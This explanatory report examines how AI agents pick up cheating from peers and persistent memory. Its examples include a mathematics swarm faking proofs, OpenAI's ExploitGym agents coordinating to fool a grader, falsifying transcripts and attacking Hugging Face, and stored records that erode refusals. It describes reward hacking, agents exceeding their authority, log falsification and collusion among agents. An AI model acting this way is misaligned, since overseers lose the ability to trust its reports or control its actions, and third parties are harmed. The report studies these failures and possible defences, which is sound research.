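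Agents could also see in the library that cheats were going unpunished. One agent that saw this wrote that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Each problem closed to everyone else as soon as one agent had a proof accepted, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. The five agents that first refused to cheat and then changed their minds are the best evidence that the context affected willingness as well as skill. But they saw cheats succeed and lost problems to them at the same time, so it's unclear which mattered more.

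Few honest proofs were passing by then, so most new entries in the library must have been fakes. Hu and colleagues' analysis predicts that cheating will grow under these conditions.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was not a fluke. But neither it nor Clark mentions a run without the library, which is needed to distinguish copying from independent discovery. Without such a run, The Next Web has little support for its claim that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. Cutting it off would not have stopped prover-theta, but it might have stopped many of the other 13.

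### Why the objections failed

The objectors audited the library, messaged their peers, filed bug reports and proposed repairs to the grader. One announced a boycott. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over. Clark explains that the agents also had no way to dispute a result, remove a fake proof or penalise a cheat. A fake proof took effect as soon as the grader accepted it, and objecting to it changed nothing until somebody acted on the objection.

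The grader accepted every fake proof, which may also have weakened the objections, just as acceptance weakened warnings in Vaid's experiments. Some of the agents that switched to cheating also reported the flaw, so even reporting the flaw did not always stop an agent from exploiting it.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing graders one flaw at a time leaves cheating agents with the advantage. They recommend giving agents shared rules, ways to settle disputes and penalties that increase with repeat offences. These might help, but in this run a person reading the complaints as they arrived could simply have stopped the grader.

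It is also unclear how far the objections reflect what agents would do in ordinary work. One agent that objected guessed, wrongly, that the organisers had planted the problems to test its alignment, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

### Isolated agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software using a specified weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

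They ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sequence of events below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

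| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's repairs happened to erase the messages |
| 8 July | After testing resumed, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board by asking for help |
| 9–10 July | Agents on the board organised projects to fool the grader |
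| 11 July | One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds joined the attack |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut out those that remained |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and traced the attack to its own agents |

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of them took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began. The share among all 1,200 agents was lower, at 58%, presumably because some had stopped before the attack or arrived after it.

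### A check that did not exist

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check whether an agent had used the specified weakness. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes such a check, and concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail them.

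Because of this mistaken belief, the agents spent days trying to find out how the grader worked and how to make their records look honest. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face. None of this helped them, because they already had what they needed to pass.

The belief came from a public document, so several agents could have formed it independently, but the board helped to spread it. The agent that started the board told a newcomer with the same task that the grader was strict. Agents that had already seen their flags described themselves as "poisoned", and some warned others not to look at theirs. Little on the board could correct the mistake, because each agent stopped running once it submitted its work and could not report its score. In the checklist experiment, by contrast, the model received a score after each attempt and could learn from it.

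OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for solutions as a motive, while Wijk and colleagues emphasise their attempts to understand the grader. These accounts differ less than they seem to. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier judged 97 to be interested in the grader and 89 to be interested in solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

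The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and all of them were obvious, small-scale tests. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This claim is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the two accounts refer to different records.

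The false records were meant for the automatic grader. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but seldom about hiding from people. Their assigned task was to break into software, so getting past security was close to what OpenAI had asked them to practise. Their reasoning about security checks therefore may not show that circumvention spread from one overseer to another.

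### Who found the board

The 90% figure may overstate how persuasive the board was, because the agents on it were not a random sample and may have needed little persuasion. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

The full reports support this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that could solve their tasks had little reason to search for another way. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never found the board, and only 1,200 were on it.

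Self-selection alone could produce a large gap in rule-breaking between agents that use the board and agents that don't. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 agents, 1,000 will break any rule to pass, and the other 9,000 will never break one, whatever they read. If 450 of the rule-breakers and 50 of the others join the board, 90% of the agents on it break rules, compared with about 6% of the rest, even though the board has not changed any agent's behaviour.

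Wijk and colleagues worked from transcripts chosen because the agents had used the board or shown signs of taking part in the attack. They had no matched comparison group of agents that were stuck on the same tasks, with the same amount of time, but never found the board. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

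Self-selection may also help explain why so few agents raised the alarm. In the mathematics swarm, every agent had access to the library, including those disposed to object, and 24% objected. On OpenAI's board, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Those agents also had no obvious way to report a problem. Some agents did refuse to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the attack "clearly unethical".

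### What the board added

Self-selection doesn't explain everything, because behaviour on the board changed while many of the same agents were present. About 20% were taking part in the attack before one agent confirmed a way in, and over 90% took part afterwards. The board clearly gave agents means they would otherwise have lacked. It is harder to show that the board made them more willing, since an agent that was willing all along could not have joined until there was a way to join.

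The agents' reasoning offers some evidence that they influenced one another. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated over running unauthorised code, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that risked or abandoned their own tasks to gather information for the others. A desire to pass by cheating can't easily explain this behaviour, although many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of passing.

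Still, the messages were not the only cause, because training had also changed most of the agents' weights. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model had gone through training while agents were using the earlier boards. OpenAI found that this training had sometimes rewarded the model for going outside the limits of its tasks, and that its more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on.

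OpenAI's accidental erasure of the earlier messages is a rough test of this. Some agents were communicating again within a day of the restart, though they should have gone back to working alone if they had depended on those messages. This suggests that the habit of communicating was in the weights, or that impossible tasks were enough to bring it back. Either way, the incident is not a case of learning from context alone.

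### Incidents and experiments

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment that avoided self-selection by assigning agents to their peers at random. In one set of 60 teams, agents cheated 60.0% of the time with a silent peer, 65.0% with an honest one and 71.7% with a deviant one. Compared with a silent peer, a deviant peer thus added about 12 percentage points to an already high rate. In Vaid's controlled experiments, exposure could have a far greater effect when agents saw working code marked as accepted, so no single figure for peer influence will fit every setting.

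The incidents include conditions that these experiments left out. Vaid's networks ran for five rounds, whereas OpenAI's agents had days to divide up work and appoint coordinators. Probably no one would have designed an experiment in which hundreds of agents struggled to defeat a check that didn't exist.

The incidents do not show how often agents behave this way, because nobody publishes a report when agents use a shared library honestly. But more cases are coming to light. Clark describes 18,000 posts on another improvised board, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's asked for answers and shared ways around their restrictions. That was in mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

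Developers can turn an incident into an experiment. OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, while OpenAI reports a rate of 0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the test included messages from other agents. If it didn't, a difficult or impossible task was enough to lead Sol to exceed its authority about half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

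In a related test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. The test changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. But text in the context may be able to restrain this behaviour as well as encourage it.

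## Agents with persistent memory

OpenAI's repairs erased the messages that its agents had left for one another, and the agents had to start again. Many developers now build agents with persistent memory, which is stored text that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. This memory lets an agent improve with experience while its weights stay fixed. It also removes a limit that applied to most of the earlier cases, where the effect of an example ended when the example left the context.

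### Writing, keeping and retrieving

Memory works in three steps. After a task, the agent writes a record of what it did and how well it scored. A rule then decides which records to keep. When a new task arrives, a search retrieves the records that look most relevant and adds them to the context. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the result as

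*y* = π([*x*; *M*(*x*)])

Here *x* is the new task, *M*(*x*) is the set of records retrieved for it, π is the model and *y* is its response. The weights of π never change, so the retrieved records are in-context examples from the agent's own past.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with persistent memory that handles customer requests. It is instructed to search its past lessons before completing a task, and it has tools for saving a new lesson, correcting an old one and rating the lessons it used.

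Each step can make a temporary effect last. Suppose an agent pads a summary and gets a high score. If it records that longer summaries score well, the note remains available after the conversation ends. If the memory keeps only high-scoring work, the padded summary stays while honest summaries with lower scores are lost. The search retrieves work from similar tasks, so it returns the padded summary whenever the agent has another article to summarise. If the agent pads the new summary too, the memory gains a second padded example.

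How much memory increases cheating depends largely on what the agent writes in it. When Vaid gave one agent's notes to a fresh agent, cheating rose slightly or not at all, perhaps because the notes left out the cheat. Hu and colleagues' agents shared a memory that stored whole solutions with their verdicts, which leaves out much less than notes like these.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely agents follow their records of past tasks. They studied one agent that answered questions about medical records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any mistakes. When the researchers replaced the driving agent's retrieved outputs with correct ones, its performance improved immediately.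 If the agent stored everything it produced, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions grew over time, because each copied mistake became a record for later tasks to copy. These mistakes were not attempts to cheat, but an agent could store and copy a high-scoring cheat in the same way.

### Harmless memories and lost refusals

An agent's memory can weaken a check on its behavior even if the memory contains no examples of misconduct. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder 480B, a large Alibaba model, work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and draw strategies from its attempts. They then put the strategies in the agent's context and gave it 160 requests for malicious programs.

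Without the strategies, the agent refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%), and one attack succeeded (0.6%). With them, it refused 87 (54.4%), and 33 attacks succeeded (20.6%). In the other 40 cases, the agent neither refused nor produced what the attacker wanted. The strategies also helped with the intended work, raising the agent's success rate on a sample of 50 software problems from 46% to 60%.

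The comparison was with no memory, so any text of the same length might have had this effect. Lowet and Kurzeja had found that long harmless passages can weaken a safety instruction. Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility with other agents. They built memories from harmless tasks only, then gave the agents harmful tasks. In a control condition, they removed the memory and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful tasks in a web browser.

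| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions had almost no effect, so the content of the records must have caused most of the increase. In a related experiment with seven models and three sets of harmful tasks, memory raised the rate in all 21 combinations. When agents kept adding to their memories as they worked, the rate rose early and never returned to its starting level.

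To find out why, the researchers read cases in which retrieved records had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They concluded that records of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but never when to stop. For example, a household robot's record of lighting something makes the robot more likely to light something when it shouldn't. Retrieving more records made the agents less safe, even though each record was harmless on its own. This fits the Bayesian account of many-shot jailbreaking, if each completed task counts as slight evidence that the assistant does whatever it is asked.

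Some of the increase came from the agent becoming more competent rather than more willing to do harm. In some cases, the records only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously tried and failed to complete. These made up at most 17% of the cases examined in the browser, but between 18% and 39% of those in the household. The fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues found is better evidence of a change in willingness.

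A larger memory can also do more harm. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave AI office assistants the same test requests after different amounts of routine history. The assistants made mistakes such as giving one patient's details to another. With memory systems that searched widely through old records, the rate of mistakes caused by memory reached 30% to 50% as the history grew. The upward trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the history, so the amount of history mattered more than its order. The rates would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused problems in a pilot.

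Seeing examples of ordinary work had the side effect of making these agents act less cautiously than they were trained to, but none of them learned how to circumvent a check.

### Shortcuts that users reward

Shao and colleagues also tested memories that did contain rewarded misconduct. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, in which a harmful shortcut had scored well. In one customer service case, the history listed a success rate of 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explanations of company policy. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, the agent refunded the customer's latest order and cited those figures as its reason.

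The table shows how many of the ten cases in each field an AI judge marked as unsafe.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

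Human judges reached nearly the same totals, and no model did anything unsafe without the memory. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together took the harmful shortcut in 76 of 120 cases. This matches the paper's headline finding that leading models such as these did so in more than 60% of cases, but GPT-5's own rate was 35%. All seven models tested are now well behind the leading ones.

Any of these models could already issue a refund, so the history changed their propensity, not their capability. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment tests only the last of the three steps, how an agent acts on a bad record, and not whether it would have written or kept one. A history of the same length in which honest actions had scored best would have been a better control than no memory.

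The researchers suggest that high stakes make a model's safety training override the lesson in its memory. The finance results fit this explanation, with 22 unsafe responses out of 70 compared with 63 in service. The medical results fit less well, with 50 out of 70. When a user asked about a gunshot wound, Claude Sonnet 4 told them to get to an emergency room, but Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The finance cases may also have been easier to refuse for a reason other than high stakes, since in at least one the user openly planned to steal from a grandmother's retirement account.

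In a separate test, the agent, Qwen2.5 72B, built its own memory while dealing with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a single rewarded shortcut can change an agent's later behavior. But it involved one model and ten test requests, and the researchers identified the refund by searching the logs after the collapse. To confirm the cause, they would have to delete that record and rerun the agent from round 50, which they do not report doing.

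Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *MemEvoBench*. They gave nine models memories containing some misleading advice, then stored each answer for use in later rounds. In one condition, they also stored feedback from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution. On questions about topics such as health and money, the models gave unsafe answers 76% of the time in the first round, with or without this feedback. By the third round, the models' individual results average about 86% with the feedback and 75% without it, so biased feedback raised the rate by roughly ten points.

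The researchers found a similar rise on a second set of tasks, in which agents used tools such as email. But on these tasks, unsafe behaviour also rose from round to round in the two models they tested without memory, so later rounds may simply have had harder tasks.

### Whether one hack leads to the next

Roth and colleagues call reward hacking "addictive". They ran each model through 20 series of ten Wordle games. Once a model had read the hidden answer, it was far more likely to do so again later in the same series than its overall rate would suggest. The games in each series shared one context, but a saved record of them could carry the same information into a later session.

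The comparison doesn't show that the first hack caused the later ones. Suppose a model reads the answer in 80% of games in half the series and never reads it in the other half. Its overall rate is 40%. Its rate after a first hack is 80%, even though hacking has no effect on later games, because only the hack-prone series contain a first hack. Games that follow a first hack also come later in a series, when the model has had more time to find the file.

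Still, the context probably had an effect, even if the hack itself was not the part that mattered. Every series for a given model started with the same weights and much the same instructions, so a lasting difference between series has to come from text that accumulated during the games. The exception is that chance differences in the secret words might have made some series more prone to hacking.

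The simplest explanation is that a model that has found the file once knows where to look. In a related test, models hacked less often when the researchers made the file harder to find, so knowing its location should help. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro began a new game by planning to reuse a file it had decrypted in the previous one. The model had learned a method from context, but this doesn't show that it had become more willing to cheat.

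An experiment could separate the hack's effect on the model's willingness from its effect on the model's knowledge by choosing the first game at random. Some series would start with a game the model had hacked, and others with an equally long game it had won honestly. The experimenter would then move the file. If the model still looked for the file more often in the series that started with a hack, the hack would have changed its willingness as well as its knowledge.

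### How selection fills a memory with cheats

Even if an agent rarely cheats and never becomes more willing to, its memory can come to hold a large share of cheats. Suppose an agent cheats on a fraction *c* of its attempts and its cheats always pass. Its honest attempts pass with probability *h*, and the memory stores only work that passes. The share of cheats in memory is then

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *h*)

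The table uses *c* = 2%. The last column gives the chance that at least one of four records picked at random from memory is a cheat.

| Honest attempts that pass | Honest records from 100 attempts | Cheats from 100 attempts | Cheats as a share of memory | At least one cheat in four records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.4 | 2 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 29.4 | 2 | 6.4% | 23% |
| 5% | 4.9 | 2 | 29% | 75% |

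The agent cheats equally often in all three rows, but fewer honest attempts pass on harder tasks, so cheats make up a larger share of the memory. If the memory stored every attempt, that share would be 2% however hard the tasks were. Storing only successful attempts, which is meant to improve the memory, therefore increases the share of cheats in it.

Retrieval can make this worse because it selects records of similar tasks. An agent facing a hard problem will mostly retrieve records of other hard problems, where cheating is most common. If 6% of all records in memory show cheating, the share could therefore be 29% among those retrieved for the hardest tasks.

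If the agent also copies what it retrieves, cheats make up a larger share of its records. For example, if it cheats 20% of the time when it retrieves at least one cheat and 2% of the time otherwise, it cheats on about 15% of attempts at the hardest tasks, and cheats make up 78% of the new records. On the tasks where 30% of honest attempts pass, cheats make up 18% of the new records.

No experiment has measured this process in a single agent that builds its own memory. In Hu and colleagues' chains, cheating persisted mainly on problems that the agents seldom solved honestly, which supports the general argument.

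### Filtering and expiry

An obvious remedy is to check work before storing it. Xiong and colleagues compared four storage rules for two of their agents. They reported success rates on the agents' tasks, not rates of cheating.

| What the memory held | Medical records | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Those examples and all later work | 13.0% | 32.5% |
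| Those examples and work that an AI judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Those examples and work close to the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

The agent did worse when it stored all its past work than when it kept only a fixed set of examples, and it did best with a strict filter on what it stored. But the strict filter compared each piece of work with the right answer, which developers seldom have for a deployed agent. Using an AI judge to choose what to store was less reliable, and on the driving task the agent did worse with the judge's selections than with the fixed examples.

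A filter cannot remove cheats if it relies on the grader that already accepted them. A separate reviewer could help a good deal. If it removed 90% of the cheats and no honest work, the share of cheats on the hardest tasks in the example above would fall from 29% to 4%. If it also rejected half of the honest work, the share would be 8%.

Developers could also store more examples of the behavior they want. When Zhao and colleagues included an agent's own refusals of harmful tasks in its memory, it carried out harmful tasks much less often, but it also completed fewer harmless ones. Records of refusals seem to make an agent more likely to refuse, much as records of completed tasks make it more likely to act.

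Expiry removes records after they have been stored. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved, which cut the medical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing its accuracy. But an agent will often retrieve the record of a shortcut that works on many tasks, so this rule would probably leave it in place. Xiong and colleagues also deleted records that had led to poor results. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with the AI judge, because the judge sometimes rejected useful records.

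Indirect evidence supports deleting old records whatever their quality. Al-Tawaha and colleagues report that office assistants with a short memory that favoured recent events hardly became less safe as their history grew. Old records can also be dangerous because they are out of date. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), agents that relied on outdated memories of a simulated world died in 74.4% of runs, compared with 28.0% for agents with no memory.

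A cheat can keep working for as long as the flaw in the grader remains. If the agent copies it into a new record before the old one expires, the expiry period starts again for the copy. Deleting a record also doesn't remove a lesson that the agent has already drawn from it and saved in a summary. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists checking that deletion has worked among the field's main gaps. Nobody has tested whether expiry stops a self-taught cheat.

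### Labels and corrections

Shao and colleagues tested a label telling agents that the memories were "for reference only" and that they must make their own decisions. For the coding agent, successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1% and refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the cases with harmful shortcuts, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent still solved 60% of the sample of software problems, so the label did not measurably reduce its performance there. The label has little enough downside to be worth using, but it recovered less than a third of the lost refusals.

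The label may work less well on cheats that an agent can reuse directly, since a similar header barely reduced copying among Vaid's coding agents. A more informative label might show how the work passed, such as whether a person read it or only an automatic test ran. Vaid's results suggest that removing signs of approval would reduce copying, but no one has tried this with an agent's own memory.

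Xie and colleagues tested a warning to evaluate memories critically and a tool that let the agent correct them. On the question-and-answer tasks, the warning cut unsafe answers in the first round from 76% to 56%, and adding the correction tool cut them to 38%. Agents with the tool could also search the web, so the tool may not account for all of the further drop. On the tasks with email and similar tools, where agents could not search the web, the warning cut the rate only from 76% to 72%, and adding the correction tool cut it to 69%.

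A correction tool is also better suited to false memories than to memories of cheating. An agent can look up whether coffee is a safe treatment for headaches, but a record that a trick passed the grader is true, so the agent has to recognise that it should not use the trick again.

### Audits and outside supervision

An audit may check records as the agent retrieves them or search the memory after something has gone wrong. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested the first kind. Before the agent responded, their monitor used each request and the records retrieved for it to predict whether the response would cause harm. It caught 97% of harmful cases in a medical office and 98% in a university registry, but its reported scores imply that about half of its warnings in the medical office and about 60% in the registry were false alarms. A false alarm may do little harm, since the agent can answer without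 its memory. But the monitor looked for signs such as a record about the wrong person, and a cheat saved from a similar task would not show them.

A separate experiment gave the researchers another reason to want an outside check. Agents that could use a computer's files and commands exposed passwords and other credentials more often as their memory grew, and no agent ever flagged the unsafe behaviour.

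*MemAudit* (2026) proposes the second kind of audit, which traces harm to the records that caused it and removes them. It warns that the audit may delete useful memories, and recommends using it alongside preventive checks. The method deals with records that an attacker planted. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, with a way to return to an earlier version, but they did not test this. Such a log would have made it easy to rerun their agent from round 50.

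Even with a full log, someone has to work out which record led to the bad behavior. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory systems, describes it as unresolved how a system can distinguish a memory that caused a success from one that was merely present. Tracing a cheat is harder than tracing a mistake, because the cheat appears in the log as a success. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends avoiding some of the problem by storing as little as possible and keeping stored records open to review and withdrawal.

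Outside supervision has the best reported results but the least direct evidence. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a separate model comment on agents' tasks, reasoning and results while the agents trained themselves, and added a summary of the comments to the agents' instructions. The researchers then measured how often the agents resisted harmful shortcuts in a test based on Shao and colleagues' cases. One model resisted 73.2% of the time, compared with 43.9% for a version trained with a fixed safety prompt. Another rose from 39.0% to 53.7%. The other four models gained between 2 and 5 points, which, judging from the percentages, was probably only one or two cases each.

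These agents' weights changed during training, so the supervisor may have worked by influencing what they learned. A direct test would keep the weights fixed and have the supervisor review each record before an agent stored it. The supervisor would also need to see how the work passed, because it could not tell from a high score alone whether the agent had cheated.
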